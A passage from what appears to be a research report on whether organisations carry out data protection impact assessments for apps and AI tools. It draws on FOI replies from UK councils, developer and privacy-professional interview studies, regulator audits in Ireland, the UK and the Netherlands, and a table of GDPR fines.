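That is not very surprising, because a PIA doesn't include a review of the code. The diary company's DPIA could correctly identify the risk that an intruder would copy stored chats, and a programmer could still leave the database password in the app. To catch this mistake, the company would have to list a code scan among its safeguards and then run it.

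Iwaya and colleagues advise companies to do at least a short PIA, and suggest using a mobile-health questionnaire. In their 2024 review, they later warned that this kind of questionnaire might not satisfy regulators. It might still be a useful start for a company that has done nothing.

### Asking public bodies

No later study appears to have repeated the requests to app companies or sent similar ones to the makers of AI chatbots. Since 2024, most requests for DPIAs of AI tools seem to have gone to public bodies, particularly in Britain. Under freedom-of-information law, a British public body must normally say whether it holds a requested document, so these requests are much less likely to go unanswered.

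In August 2024, several British councils received the same request, asking which AI tools or other algorithms they used to help make decisions and for any DPIAs of the processes involved. Pembrokeshire County Council received it on 15 August (*Automated Decision Making and Automated Decision Support Tools and Systems*). Dover District Council named one tool, ATLAS, which transfers data to local authorities, and replied that it held no DPIA. In September, Rushcliffe Borough Council (2024) replied that it was trialling Copilot and answered the DPIA question with "N/A".

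These answers are clearer than no answer, but they still need careful interpretation. ATLAS may only move data from one system to another, or a different public body may have assessed it. The request to Rushcliffe was about decisions, so the council may have meant only that Copilot played no part in them. But if its staff used Copilot with residents' emails, the council should at least have checked whether the trial needed an assessment. The Dutch government found four high risks in the same product that December.

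Nobody appears to have added up the councils' answers to calculate a compliance rate. The answers do show that researchers could calculate one by sending every council a better-worded request for each tool's name, the date the council began using it with personal data, and the date of the DPIA or of the decision not to do one.

A newer series of requests concerns AI scribes, programs that listen to medical consultations and draft the notes. The requester asks NHS bodies which products they use or have entered in their DPIA registers, and how long the DPIA or contract allows them to keep recordings. Gloucestershire Health and Care NHS Foundation Trust replied in *Ambient voice technology (AI scribes)*, published on 26 August 2026, that it used none and had none in its register.

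The requester plans to publish the combined results, which could indirectly reveal missing DPIAs, for instance if a trust uses an AI scribe but has no record of how long it keeps the audio. But the requester does not ask for the DPIAs themselves, so the results will be of little use for judging their quality.

Freedom-of-information law covers a hospital that buys an AI scribe but generally not the company that makes it, and it does not cover a private mood-diary app at all.

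### Searching for published assessments

Researchers can also look for DPIAs that organisations have published online. *Privacy impact assessment reports*, a 2012 study of reports from five countries, described published reports as the best evidence of how organisations conduct PIAs. Published reports let readers judge the reasoning instead of relying on a company's yes-or-no answer.

Some public bodies now publish at least a list of the assessments they have completed. Wirral University Teaching Hospital's *Data Protection Impact Assessments Completed 2026* (2026) lists nine projects approved between 6 January and 26 March. Four have AI in their names, including a scribe and a tool for prostate diagnosis. All nine have "No" in the column headed "High Risk Identified".

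That column is hard to interpret. A system that listens to consultations handles health data and would probably be high-risk without safeguards, so the hospital may mean the risk that remained after it added them. Readers also cannot tell from the list whether the hospital uses AI tools it never assessed. To find out, someone would have to compare the list with the hospital's contracts and software.

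A published DPIA can help outsiders check whether it was done on time. British Transport Police's *Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA)* (2026) for live facial recognition gives an intended start of December 2025, but the project team submitted the form on 10 February 2026. According to the form, a DPIA must come before the project begins. The dates do not prove a breach, because the launch may have been delayed, but they give outsiders a reason to ask when it took place.

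Such police documents are not direct evidence of GDPR compliance. When the Metropolitan Police assessed their use of facial recognition on existing images, they cited section 64 of the UK's Data Protection Act 2018, a separate rule for law enforcement.

Publishing a DPIA is most useful when experts can examine the full text. Germany's Corona-Warn-App alerted people who had been near an infected user. *Analysis and Constructive Criticism of the Official Data Protection Impact Assessment* (2025) found that the app's official DPIA covered the app's functions but neglected the rest of the processing. The DPIA included too little about the servers that received data from infected users' phones, although much of the risk depended on what those servers logged and deleted. A later version was much better.

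The health authorities had a DPIA, so asking them whether one existed would not have revealed that weakness. The makers of the 27 mental health apps supplied only two reports in total, so outsiders had little comparable material to examine.

Such searches also miss any assessment that an organisation keeps private. In *Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport’s consultation* (2021), the British legal charity Public Law Project called for government DPIAs to go into a searchable database by default. The database would not cover private app companies.

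Iwaya and colleagues suggest that app stores set stricter privacy requirements for high-risk apps, which could fill part of that gap. A store could, for example, ask the maker of every mental health app sold in the EU whether it had completed a DPIA and when. Companies could lie, but a blank field would be easier to interpret than an unanswered email, and a regulator could ask to see the DPIA of any company that answered yes.

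## What developers and AI teams say they do

Researchers mostly study how companies handle impact assessments by interviewing employees. Interviews can reveal who writes the assessments and why some teams never start one, but they can't be used to estimate a compliance rate because the samples are small and the participants are volunteers. Many researchers also ask about privacy work in general, without counting impact assessments separately.

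### The 2024 scoping review

Iwaya and colleagues reviewed 45 publications on PIAs in practice. They searched four research databases, kept 42 of the 746 records they found, and added three more from citations. Of the 45, 19 concern public bodies, such as health services and police forces, and only 10 concern private companies, so the review is a better guide to what governments do than to what app developers do.

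Publications differ on how common PIAs are. Three works from 2012, on Canada and New Zealand, describe them as commonplace or widespread. Later studies found that people who build software and medical devices often did not know about PIAs or did not use them. Both may be right, since the older works mainly describe government practice. The evidence for the later view is narrow, because Iwaya led two of the three studies that the review cites for it, including the one on 27 mental health apps.

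Iwaya and colleagues also checked the quality of the research. Of 28 qualitative studies, only 10 adequately described their data collection, and only five adequately described their data analysis. Only one of the four surveys had a representative sample. That survey's respondents were 17 of the EU's 27 national regulators, so it could not show how many companies carry out assessments.

The review ranks 17 kinds of obstacle by how many publications mention them. Weaknesses in the methods come first. Practitioners find the methods complicated and the risk scores subjective. Badly run assessments are second, followed by assessments that organisations complete as a formality, sometimes after they have settled the design. Missing internal procedures, poor knowledge of privacy, and a lack of staff or money come next. This order partly reflects who took part in the research, because complaints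 about the methods come from people who run PIAs, not from developers who have never heard of them.

### What assessment professionals describe

Wairimu and colleagues interviewed 26 privacy professionals in early 2025, 19 of them from European countries, counting Russia and Turkey. The interviewees included DPOs, lawyers, consultants and a few engineers. The researchers recruited them through their own contacts and accepted only people with experience of PIAs. The interviews are therefore evidence of how organisations carry out assessments, but not of how many do none.

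The work often falls to one person. A Lithuanian consultant guessed that 99% of organisations assign data protection to a single employee, and an American privacy engineer usually saw one person from the business side complete the form. Fourteen of the 26 had developed their own methods. Twelve had no explicit standard for deciding whether a finished assessment was good enough. Of the 21 who discussed consulting data subjects, 11 said it rarely or never happened.

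Five participants said that organisations mostly treat the assessment as an afterthought, and six said that nobody reviews it once it is finished. These numbers are minimums, because the interviews were conversational and participants may have seen problems they did not mention.

Five of the 26 participants had already done a FRIA. Most of the others had not, or did not know what it was. One participant worried about "assessment fatigue" if companies had to complete several overlapping forms for the same system. Another thought companies could save time and money by extending the DPIA to cover the FRIA's requirements.

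### What AI teams describe

*We are not Future-ready* (Klymenko, Meisenbacher and colleagues, 2025) reports on interviews held between June and August 2024 with 25 AI developers, nearly all based in Europe. Fourteen worked directly on AI systems and 11 integrated AI into other products.

The researchers showed the developers a list of privacy measures for AI systems. Most developers knew many of them, but few had used much beyond anonymisation and similar techniques. The organisational measures on the list were managing training data, aligning models and using secure hardware. They did not include DPIAs, so the results are only indirect evidence about assessments.

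The 25 developers also ranked five privacy risks by urgency, and their rankings differed widely. Harmful uses of AI, poor data management and memorised training data each came first for seven developers. Some ranked a risk low because an attacker would need rare skills, and others because they thought a solution already existed. If one developer alone scores an AI product's risks for a DPIA, the scores may therefore depend heavily on who that developer is.

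Klymenko and colleagues also summarise an earlier study by Lee and colleagues, who looked mainly at North American companies. The participants included designers, product managers and engineers. Many were unaware of the privacy threats particular to AI and felt poorly equipped to deal with them.

In 2025, the AI practitioners who tried the drafting tool *Privy* said that their teams rarely treated privacy as a core priority, and that they felt little obligation to act unless a privacy expert raised a concern. They also had no systematic way to look for risks when a product combined several data flows and outside components.

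A team like this would probably rarely start a DPIA on its own initiative. Its company may still have one if the legal department insists.

### What software developers describe

*Privacy Engineering in the Wild* (2022) gives the clearest count. Between August 2020 and January 2021, researchers interviewed 30 software practitioners from 29 companies in nine countries. On a form filled in before the interviews, four practitioners (13%) said they used a PIA method, and 16 (53%) said they used no privacy-engineering method. In the interviews, participants mentioned PIAs only twice among the strategies they had used.

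Some participants may have overstated what they do when they filled in the form. Two named privacy standards on it that nobody mentioned in the interviews. But 21 of the 30 lived in Sri Lanka, Brazil or Australia and only four in Europe, so the GDPR may not have required a DPIA for many of their products. Sixteen worked with sensitive personal data, which makes the low number more worrying than it would be for developers who don't handle such data.

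Twenty-four of these practitioners had started discussions about privacy at work, and 22 planned for it when they built or changed a system, but without a formal procedure. A developer may therefore remove an unnecessary field from a form and warn a manager about a log file that leaks personal data without connecting either to a privacy impact assessment.

For *Those things are written by lawyers, and programmers are reading that* (2024), Horstmann, Domiks and colleagues interviewed 10 developers, 10 privacy experts and 10 team coordinators, such as product owners. They recruited the participants in late 2022 from 16 countries through Upwork, a freelancing website. They asked participants about PIAs, privacy by design, data minimisation and the "fair information practices", a set of basic privacy principles.

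Nine of the 10 experts knew all four concepts. Five developers did not recognise the concepts by name but said they had used them, and three others were unaware of most of them. These figures combine the four concepts, so they do not show how many developers knew what a PIA was. Developers can easily practise data minimisation without knowing the term, but a PIA is harder to produce unknowingly because it is a document.

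One developer said they had never seen anyone carry out "a proper formal assessment" of whether a finished product met its privacy requirements, even at large organisations. A company can write a good DPIA before launch and still never check whether its programmers followed it.

Open-source developers often have no legal department to ask. *An Exploratory Mixed-Methods Study on General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) Compliance* (2024) surveyed such developers, 56 of them according to Khedkar and colleagues. Fifteen had consulted legal teams about the GDPR. Others relied on training, online resources or their own judgement, and one thought there was "really no good way" to evaluate compliance. Many respondents may not have been controllers, in which case they did not need to do a DPIA.

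### Why privacy professionals report more assessments than developers

All of the professionals in the 2025 interviews had experience of PIAs, while four of the 30 software practitioners reported using a PIA method. The professionals took part because they work on assessments, and the practitioners because they build software, so this gap does not mean that their employers behaved so differently.

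Surveys of organisations have a similar problem if the questionnaire goes to the DPO or a privacy manager. Organisations that employ such a person are more likely to have DPIAs, and a company with no DPO and no DPIA may never receive the questionnaire. The DPO also knows where the files are and has some reason to present the work favourably.

Two older studies had limited samples. A 2017 study used interviews with 14 Dutch data protection officers (DPOs), each from a different organisation, so it excluded organisations without a DPO. A 2014 survey had 148 respondents from the British government and private sector, but Iwaya and colleagues did not consider its sample representative. Both studies also predate the GDPR's legal duty to carry out impact assessments.

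Small companies are probably the most likely to be missing from surveys. In interviews with 12 senior British executives, published in 2018, large organisations found the GDPR mostly manageable, while small and medium-sized ones generally struggled with it. A survey that mainly reaches companies with a privacy department would therefore give too favourable a picture.

Samples of developers can also be too favourable, because those who agree to talk about privacy for an hour probably care about it more than those who don't. Horstmann and colleagues mentioned privacy in their invitation, and 15 of the 31 developers they approached declined, compared with two of the 12 privacy experts. Klymenko and colleagues contacted more than 150 people on LinkedIn and interviewed 17 of them, plus eight personal contacts or referrals.

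### The reasons people give

**It is the lawyers' job.** This explanation has the best support. Horstmann and colleagues cite interviews with six senior engineers who saw privacy as a legal matter and thought lawyers should supply the rules. In their own study, 19 of the 20 developers and privacy experts said they often had no direct contact with each other. One of the DPOs and lawyers interviewed by Khedkar and colleagues described the two professions as living in "two completely different worlds".

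The relationship can also be hostile. Six of Horstmann's 10 experts said that developers saw them as a disruption, and one called themselves "the enemy". Interviews for *We Are Not There Yet* (2023) suggest that one reason is that privacy professionals often audit and criticize their colleagues' work.

The duty to carry out the assessment falls on the controller, so developers are partly right to leave it to others, but the experts still need developers' help. Five of Horstmann's experts had trouble doing their work because colleagues had not given them enough information. Not all developers want to hand over responsibility. In the 2020–21 interviews, 13 of the 30 practitioners considered privacy a duty of the whole organisation, and eight felt personally responsible for it.

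**Developers lack knowledge of the duty.** Twenty-three of those 30 practitioners said they had no training specifically on privacy, and most of those who said they were familiar with privacy laws knew them only superficially. Horstmann and colleagues cite a study of 36 developers that also found they lacked formal knowledge of PIAs.

A DPO can make up for this ignorance, so it is less certain how often it causes a company to skip a DPIA. The most direct link is confusion between privacy and security, which Iwaya and colleagues say may lead people to misjudge whether they need a PIA. Eight of the 10 coordinators in Horstmann's study brought up encryption and authentication when asked about privacy.

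Badly worded screening forms make such mistakes more likely. An American consultant told Wairimu and colleagues that a team may answer no when asked whether its project uses "personal data". Questions about names or biometric data are harder to get wrong.

*Changes in Conducting Data Protection Risk Assessment and After GDPR implementation* (2023) found through focus groups that privacy professionals usually had no training in risk assessment, which made DPIAs difficult to run. This lack of training would better explain why some DPIAs are weak than why others are never done.

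There is also good evidence, from both experts and developers, of privacy work starting late. Four of Horstmann's experts had joined projects after the product was already in use, and three of the developers said that privacy work usually began in the testing phase. However, nine experts and six developers described starting at the beginning, so practice varies, sometimes for the same person.

Doing a DPIA late mainly limits its effect. A team can still write one during testing, but it will be tempted to justify the design instead of changing it.

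**They have no time.** This reason has moderate support. Five of Wairimu's 26 participants said DPIAs take a lot of time, and nine said people see them as a burden. In the 2020–21 interviews, two practitioners blamed deadlines, and seven regarded privacy laws as a burden that held back innovation and favoured larger competitors.

Companies that say they lack time for a DPIA have often given other work, such as a product launch, higher priority. Six of the 10 developers in Horstmann's study said that companies did not treat privacy as a priority. Time is a more serious constraint for a business with five employees, where the person who should write the assessment may also answer support emails and fix the server.

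Seven of Wairimu's participants thought enforcement was weak, and several had seen no follow-up from regulators on completed DPIAs. One said the regulator always complained about a lack of resources. It is plausible that companies skip DPIAs because of this, but the participants were describing other people's motives. Hardly anyone would tell an interviewer that they had knowingly broken the law because they did not expect to be caught.

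However, 23 of the 30 practitioners said that pressure to comply with privacy laws and standards was a main concern. They may worry about breaches and large fines without worrying about a missing document. Regulators' findings and actions when they inspect companies are better evidence of the risk than these impressions.

**They are unsure who the controller is.** There is little direct evidence for this. Iwaya and colleagues found one publication on confusion about processors and joint controllers, in organisations that use several global service providers. Five of the 30 practitioners thought their customers were responsible for privacy because customers decide what the software does and run it themselves, and in some cases that is legally correct.

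Wairimu's participants disagreed about who inside an organisation should do the data protection impact assessment (DPIA). Some thought the data protection officer (DPO) should be responsible, while others wanted the DPO only to review and sign the result. One said that a business employee is formally responsible but often knows too little, so the DPO has to help or even lead. When people disagree like this, each may assume the other has started the DPIA.

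### How a developer can truthfully say "I never did one"

A company's programmers may never see its DPIA. Interviewees in *Understanding the Implementation of Technical Measures* (2022) described a process in which the product team and compliance officers analyse a project's risks to determine which measures the company needs. "Go-betweens" connect the lawyers with the technical staff. All 10 coordinators in Horstmann's study had this role, receiving privacy requirements from the experts and passing them on to the developers.

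A programmer can truthfully tell a researcher that they have never done a DPIA, even if a DPIA led to the code they wrote. For the mood diary, the head of product answered the DPO's questions about storage, and the chief executive approved the DPIA. The programmer who wrote the deletion program received only the task "delete chats after 90 days".

The programmer may have contributed to a DPIA without knowing it. If the DPO had sent a form called "new feature questionnaire", the programmer could have described much of the processing without recognising the term DPIA. This would fit the five developers who had used privacy concepts without knowing their names.

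Whether developers see the finished assessment depends on the company. Of the 15 professionals who discussed internal sharing with Wairimu and colleagues, 14 shared their reports with somebody. One gave the project team copies and encouraged them to read the sections on risk, while another sent reports mainly to senior managers. The fifteenth said the report was set aside and forgotten.

The DPO can also be wrong. They may truthfully say that the company has a DPIA without realising that it does not cover a feature a programmer added later, such as one that summarises a user's month with a language model. External DPOs are particularly likely to miss such changes because, as Khedkar and colleagues point out, they may not have easy access to the source code. Researchers could avoid both errors by choosing one feature, asking the programmer and the DPO about it separately, and asking to see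 the assessment.

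## What regulators and public auditors find when they inspect

Unlike academic researchers, regulators and public auditors can read an organisation's internal documents and question its staff, so they can find out whether a DPIA exists, when the organisation wrote it and whether it is adequate. Few published inspections give separate counts for DPIAs that are missing, written only after launch, or inadequate.

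### Ireland's supervision of AI

Ireland's Data Protection Commission sees an unusually large number of AI products because many big technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland. Its report *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (25 September 2026) covers its dealings with companies over about 180 AI products and services between 2021 and 2025. The companies included Apple, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, TikTok and X. Some of these companies probably account for many products each, so the report describes far fewer than 180 organisations.

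AI takes up a growing share of the Irish regulator's work. In May 2026, 25% of its contact with controllers concerned AI, and 79% of that concerned generative AI, according to Linkomies in *Ireland DPC prioritises AI and prepares to issue a report*.

In these engagements, which are separate from formal inquiries, a company voluntarily discusses a product with the regulator, usually before launch, and hands over documents such as its risk assessments. The regulator then suggests changes, as it did with ChatGPT Agent. The Data Protection Commission (2026) wrote in its announcement of the report that most of the AI engagements had ended in recommendations.

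Many of the recommendations were about what companies tell people. Woollacott (2026) writes in *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements* that 72% of the regulator's "decisions" involved transparency. The regulator's own charts count recommendations, so the figure probably refers to those. The regulator warned companies against notices that are hard to find, do not address users, or belong to features people hardly use. Some companies had deliberately given little information, for instance because fraudsters who knew about a detection system might evade it. The regulator told companies that they could not make up for missing information by providing it after processing had started.

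The other main subject was whether companies could rely on legitimate interests to train AI. A DPIA should cover both subjects, but a recommendation about either does not prove that the company's DPIA was weak. For example, the DPIA may describe the processing accurately even if the welcome screen describes it badly.

The announcement gives no count of missing, late or inadequate DPIAs. Late DPIAs should be fairly rare in this group, because a company that shows the regulator its DPIA before launch has finished it in time. The full report has a chapter on good documentation and common pitfalls, which would be useful to a controller preparing for such talks.

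A regulator can take a company to court even if the company has done a DPIA. X gave the Irish regulator a DPIA and a legitimate interests assessment while developing its chatbot Grok, according to *Key takeaways from Ireland's DPC annual report* by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. In 2024 the regulator still went to court to stop X from training Grok on Europeans' public posts, the first time it had used that power.

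The Data Protection Commission's latest intervention was about AI agents that can read a user's email and direct messages. *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026), dated 4 December, reports that several companies had planned to train models on data from private messages but promised not to after talks with the regulator. Such training would also have affected people who had written to someone with an agent without knowing that it existed.

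A proper DPIA should identify that problem. The regulator's statement did not mention DPIAs, so it is unclear whether the companies overlooked the risk or assessed it and decided to go ahead.

### The UK's audits of recruitment tools

The ICO's *AI tools in recruitment* (2024) is much more specific about DPIAs. Between August 2023 and May 2024, the British regulator's auditors examined companies that develop or provide AI for finding, screening and selecting job applicants. They read policies and system documents and interviewed privacy and technical staff. The companies had agreed to be audited for compliance with the UK's version of the GDPR. The ICO left out generative AI and biometric tools, so the findings may not apply to newer products such as chatbots that interview applicants.

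Most of the companies had completed a DPIA before they used their tool to process personal data. Some had written theirs afterwards or just before the audit. Other DPIAs had no date, so the auditors could not tell whether they were late. The ICO gives no numbers for these groups, and in its DPIA findings it does not mention any company that still lacked an assessment when the auditors arrived.

Some companies wrote their DPIAs just before the audit, which suggests that announced inspections can overstate compliance. An unannounced audit would presumably have found more companies without a DPIA.

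Several providers had also wrongly described themselves as processors, and some had tried to pass all responsibility to the employers that used their tools. But most had trained one central model on applicants' data from all their customers, which normally makes a provider the controller for the training. A provider that misjudges its role may believe that it doesn't need a DPIA. The retail chain with the CV-ranking tool should therefore find out whether its vendor trains its model on the chain's applicants' data, whatever role the contract gives the vendor.

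The auditors made 296 recommendations across all subjects, including DPIAs. The companies accepted 97% of them in full and the rest in part. One participant told the ICO that the audit had "definitely prompted us to consider our DPIAs". The ICO later went back to some companies with significant outstanding risks and confirmed that they had started to carry out its recommendations, but not that they had finished.

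### Typical faults in existing DPIAs

The DPIAs that the ICO read usually stated the purpose of the processing, listed the personal data and summarised the safeguards. Many lacked one or more of these elements:

- a detailed map of how data flow through the system
- an explanation of how the company would comply with the data-protection principles
- a meaningful assessment of necessity and proportionality
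- alternatives that might achieve the same result with less personal data

A company can copy a list of data fields from its product documentation, but to supply the missing elements, someone has to question the design, as the diary company did with its retention period.

A few companies did this part well. Some recorded the minimum data their tool needed and explained why each field was essential. After doing this, one provider decided to collect no more than 10 years of an applicant's work history.

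Companies most consistently assessed the risks of inaccurate or biased output, unauthorised access, security breaches and the accidental collection of unnecessary data. Most of these are deviation risks, which arise when a tool doesn't work as intended. A company that assesses only these may never consider how its tool affects applicants when it does work as intended.

Consultation was also poor. Most companies said they had involved the relevant employees, but very few had recorded what those employees said or what changed as a result. Almost none had asked the wider public, which fits what privacy professionals told Wairimu and colleagues. In many cases, no senior manager had formally approved the DPIA.

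Most companies had not regularly reviewed their DPIAs after launch, or had kept no clear record of doing so. The auditors often could not tell whether the risks had changed or the safeguards still worked.

One company, which assessed applicants through games, had almost all of these faults, though it could truthfully have answered in a survey that it had done its DPIAs. It had written a DPIA for each component of its tool, but had not stated whether it was a controller or a processor. It had left some questions unfinished and marked others "N/A". It had listed risks to itself, not to applicants, and the relevant employees did not fully know which safeguards should be in place. It had not reviewed the DPIAs since 2019, despite several significant changes to the tool.

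Another company had built a large database of potential applicants from job-networking sites and data vendors. It had recorded its main design decisions in a DPIA, but not the alternatives, and in some cases its practice differed from what it had recorded.

The same company told people that it kept their profiles for one year, but it restarted the year whenever it added new information to a profile, so it kept most of the database indefinitely. The diary company could make a similar mistake if its server restarted the 90-day limit each time a user reopened a chat. The retention table in its DPIA would still look correct, so the company would notice the error only by checking whether old chats had been deleted.

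### AI in the Dutch central government

The ICO mainly describes the quality of DPIAs, so the Netherlands Court of Audit's *Focus on AI in central government* (2024) is more useful for finding out how many systems have no assessment. The Court asked 70 government organisations to list their AI systems, including experiments from the previous five years that had already ended. It chose organisations that affect citizens and businesses, directly or by supporting other public services. They included the tax authority, the police and the benefits agency UWV.

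The organisations listed 433 systems, of which only 5% were in the government's public Algorithm Register. For the 287 systems that were in use or on trial, the Court asked whether the organisation had made a documented risk assessment. The full Dutch version, the Algemene Rekenkamer's *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid*, gives these answers:

| Risk assessment before or during use | Systems | Share |
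|---|---|---|
| Yes | 132 | 46% |
| No | 81 | 28% |
| Unknown | 74 | 26% |

The "unknown" row is nearly as worrying as the "no" row, because an organisation that cannot say whether it has assessed its system would struggle to show a regulator that it complies.

The organisations could count human-rights assessments, security checks, quick scans and even business cases as well as DPIAs, so these figures are not a compliance rate for DPIAs. Most of the 132 assessments they reported included a DPIA, so at least 67 systems had one. If all 132 included one, and every system in the "unknown" row also had one, the total would be 206. The share of systems with a DPIA was therefore between 23% and 72%, assuming the other answers were correct.

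Not every system needed a DPIA. About two-thirds mainly improved internal processes and had no direct effect on citizens or businesses. Some of those may still have needed one, because even a program that removes names from documents has to process the names first.

Some organisations said they had done no assessment because the system used no personal data, which is a good reason if true. Others said the system used only public information, which is not a good reason because public information about a person is still personal data. A tool that analyses social-media posts, for example, may well need a DPIA.

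Others said it was too early to analyse the risks. One organisation wrote that it did not yet know exactly how its AI would work or which data it would use, and would do the analysis once a pilot had made this clear. Waiting until after the pilot is acceptable if the pilot uses invented data, but too late if it is high-risk and uses real people's data.

The Court asked about assessments "before or during" use in a single question, so the answers don't show how many were done only after use had begun. It also relied on what the organisations reported and did not check the quality of their assessments, so a careful DPIA and a one-page scan both counted as a "yes".

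Organisations also had to estimate each system's risk class under the AI Act. They put 155 systems in the lowest class and 30 in the high-risk class. The Court pointed out that they had an incentive to choose a low class, because high-risk systems will have to meet much stricter requirements. Three organisations each put their systems for comparing fingerprints in a different class, though they may have used them for different purposes. An organisation that skips a DPIA because a system is "minimal risk" under the AI Act is applying the wrong test.

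Buying software makes it harder for organisations to keep track of the AI they use. They had bought 83 of the 287 systems from outside suppliers, and one organisation worried that it might unknowingly acquire AI as part of an ordinary IT system. The AI would then be missing from its inventory and probably would not have been assessed.

The Court conducts this type of investigation quickly and publishes it without judgements or recommendations. Its annual audits examine individual algorithms in more depth. According to *Experiences on Auditing Algorithms and Artificial Intelligence in the Dutch Government*, auditors have since 2022 used documents and interviews to rate each safeguard as effective, partly effective or ineffective. If the safeguards are ineffective, auditors always classify the remaining risk as high, even if the organisation has documented them.

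### Later checks of Dutch ministries

The Auditdienst Rijk, the Dutch central government's internal audit service, examined GDPR compliance across ministries in 2019, 2020 and 2022. It found that the ministries had made progress but still struggled to make the GDPR part of their normal work. For the 2024 round, it looked at data protection by design and at whether ministries followed up on the results of their DPIAs.

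In the Ministerie van Algemene Zaken's *Brief van de minister-president, minister van Algemene Zaken* (2025), sent to parliament on 10 December 2025, the prime minister reported one favourable result: the auditors had sampled six of the ministry's DPIAs, and all six were formally adopted and up to date.

However, auditors who choose from a list of existing DPIAs cannot discover processing that lacks one, and a DPIA can be up to date without being thorough. Six is also a small sample. If a ministry had many DPIAs and a third were out of date, a random sample of six would still contain only current ones about 9% of the time.

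There are signs that Dutch public bodies do not always do DPIAs routinely, even when they are clearly mandatory. Researchers studied automated risk selection, in which software picks out people or cases for officials to check. They advised public bodies to make DPIAs a fixed part of their procedures, according to the interior ministry's 2026 response (Ministerie van BZK, *Bijlage bij Kamerbrief beleidsreactie onderzoek geautomatiseerde risicoselectie*). The ministry agreed that this was important. It also called it good practice to review a DPIA every three years even if the processing has not changed, a standard the games company in the ICO's audits would also have failed to meet.

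### Public bodies in the cloud

In 2022, the EU's regulators carried out their first coordinated check, on public bodies that use cloud services, meaning software and storage on an outside company's servers. Although the check was not about AI as such, cloud services pose a similar difficulty because the public body has to assess a system it did not build and cannot fully inspect.

Twenty-two authorities took part in the coordinated enforcement action, according to the EDPB's *Use of cloud-based services by the public sector* (2023). The EDPB's *Coordinated Enforcement Action, use of cloud-based services by the public sector* reports that they approached around 100 public bodies in areas such as health, tax and education. National methods could differ. The Belgian Data Protection Authority, for example, sent questionnaires to both public bodies and their IT suppliers, according to its *Cloud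 services in the public sector* (2023). This is a sensible precaution, because a customer may be wrong about what its supplier does with the data.

A law-firm blog post, Inside Privacy's *EDPB releases outcome of its investigation into the use of cloud-based services*, lists carrying out a risk assessment or DPIA first among the EDPB's recommendations. This suggests that some public bodies had not done so, but we can't tell from it how many.

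The Dutch central government had a similar problem two years later. In January 2025, a news item on the Netherlands Court of Audit's *ICT and open data* page reported that the government had started using cloud services "without thoroughly considering the implications and risks".

### How the results compare with developers' own accounts

The inspections with usable findings on assessments differ a lot in what they can show:

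| Inspection | No assessment | Done after launch | Done but inadequate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICO, recruitment tools | None mentioned at the time of the audit | Some | Many |
| Algemene Rekenkamer, AI in government | 81 of 287 systems, and unknown for 74 | Not separated from earlier ones | Not checked |
| Ministerie van Algemene Zaken, sample of DPIAs | Not detectable | Not reported | None of 6 out of date, but no result on their quality |

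Most of the companies the ICO audited had a DPIA before they used their tool, but developers report fewer assessments. Only 13% of the software practitioners interviewed in 2020 and 2021 said they used a PIA method, and four of the seven mental health app companies that replied to Iwaya and colleagues had done no PIA. The results differ partly because the practitioners described their own work, while the ICO's auditors asked for the company's documents.

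The samples also differ. Companies without a DPIA are probably less willing to be audited, so voluntary audits are likely to overstate compliance. Recruitment vendors also have a commercial reason to prepare, because employers need information from them for their own DPIAs and may ask for it before buying, whereas users rarely ask to see a diary app's DPIA before downloading it.

The Irish sample is more mixed than "voluntary" suggests. In 2025, the regulator had 498 supervision engagements with multinational technology companies, and it started 57% of them itself, according to Arthur Cox's *The Data Protection Commission's 2025 Annual Report*. It may have contacted some of those companies because it was worried about their products. Investigations that begin with a complaint or a data leak are still more likely to find faults, so they would make compliance look worse than it is.

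Public bodies are a poor guide to start-ups because they must have a DPO, so someone is responsible for asking whether a DPIA exists. Even so, the large Dutch organisations in the Court's survey reported no risk assessment, or did not know of one, for more than half of their current AI systems. A five-person company could well do worse, but this is a guess because none of these inspections included a random sample of small private developers.

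## How missing and weak assessments figure in findings of non-compliance

After an investigation, regulators often publish a decision that explains what the controller did, which articles it broke and what it must pay. Some decisions concern a missing or inadequate DPIA, often together with other breaches, such as processing without a valid legal basis. These decisions are good evidence of breaches of Article 35, but much weaker evidence that companies without a DPIA break other data-protection rules more often, or that they break them because they never did the assessment.

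### What each claim needs

A missing DPIA is itself a breach. A regulator must prove that the organisation is a controller, that its processing is likely to result in a high risk, and that it had no adequate DPIA when the processing began. The regulator does not need to show that data leaked or that a user was harmed. The mood-diary company would quickly lose such a case because its DPIA was late.

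It is harder to show that missing DPIAs and other breaches tend to occur together, because that requires knowing how often controllers with a sound DPIA commit the same breaches. If, for example, 30% of companies without a DPIA keep data too long, and the same share of companies with one do too, a missing DPIA is no reason to suspect a company's retention periods.

Showing that a missing DPIA allowed another breach requires evidence that the assessment would have revealed the problem and that the controller would then have fixed it. Internal emails might contain such evidence. Researchers could also compare similar companies, or the same product before and after its assessment.

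### Eight cases

Each of the cases below involved a DPIA, so they are not a random sample of controllers or of fines.

| System | State of the DPIA | Other breaches found | Sanction | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aena, facial recognition at Spanish airports (2025) | Inadequate | None punished | €10,043,002 and a suspension | Aena announced a court challenge |
| FC Barcelona, face and voice checks on members (2026) | Inadequate | None | €500,000 | Outcome unknown |
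| Mercadona, facial recognition in Spanish supermarkets (2021) | Inadequate | Legal basis, necessity, data minimisation, transparency, data protection by design | €2.52 million | Mercadona received a reduction from €3.15 million |
| Volkswagen, test car with cameras, Germany (2022) | None | No notice to other road users, no contract with a processor, incomplete records | €1.1 million | Volkswagen accepted the fine |
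| International Card Services, online identity checks, Netherlands (2023) | None before launch | None | €150,000 | Outcome unknown |
| Foodinho, algorithm managing delivery riders, Italy (2021) | None | Several, including information, retention, security and human review of automated decisions | €2.6 million | A Milan court annulled the fine, but Italy's Court of Cassation overturned that ruling in 2023 |
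| Budapest Bank, AI analysis of customers' voices, Hungary (2022) | Inadequate | Legal basis, information, right to object, data protection by design | 250 million forints, about €0.7 million | Outcome unknown |
| Snap, the chatbot My AI, UK (2024) | Provisionally inadequate, then rewritten | None | None | None needed |

The other breaches in these cases varied widely in seriousness. Mercadona used its cameras to look for people whom courts had banned from its shops, by scanning the faces of everyone who came in. According to Hunton's *Spanish DPA Fines Supermarket Chain 2,520,000 EUR for Unlawful Use*, the regulator found the scanning unlawful because none of the Article 9 exceptions for special categories of data applied. Mercadona had done a DPIA but left out the risks to its own employees, who walked past the same cameras every day.

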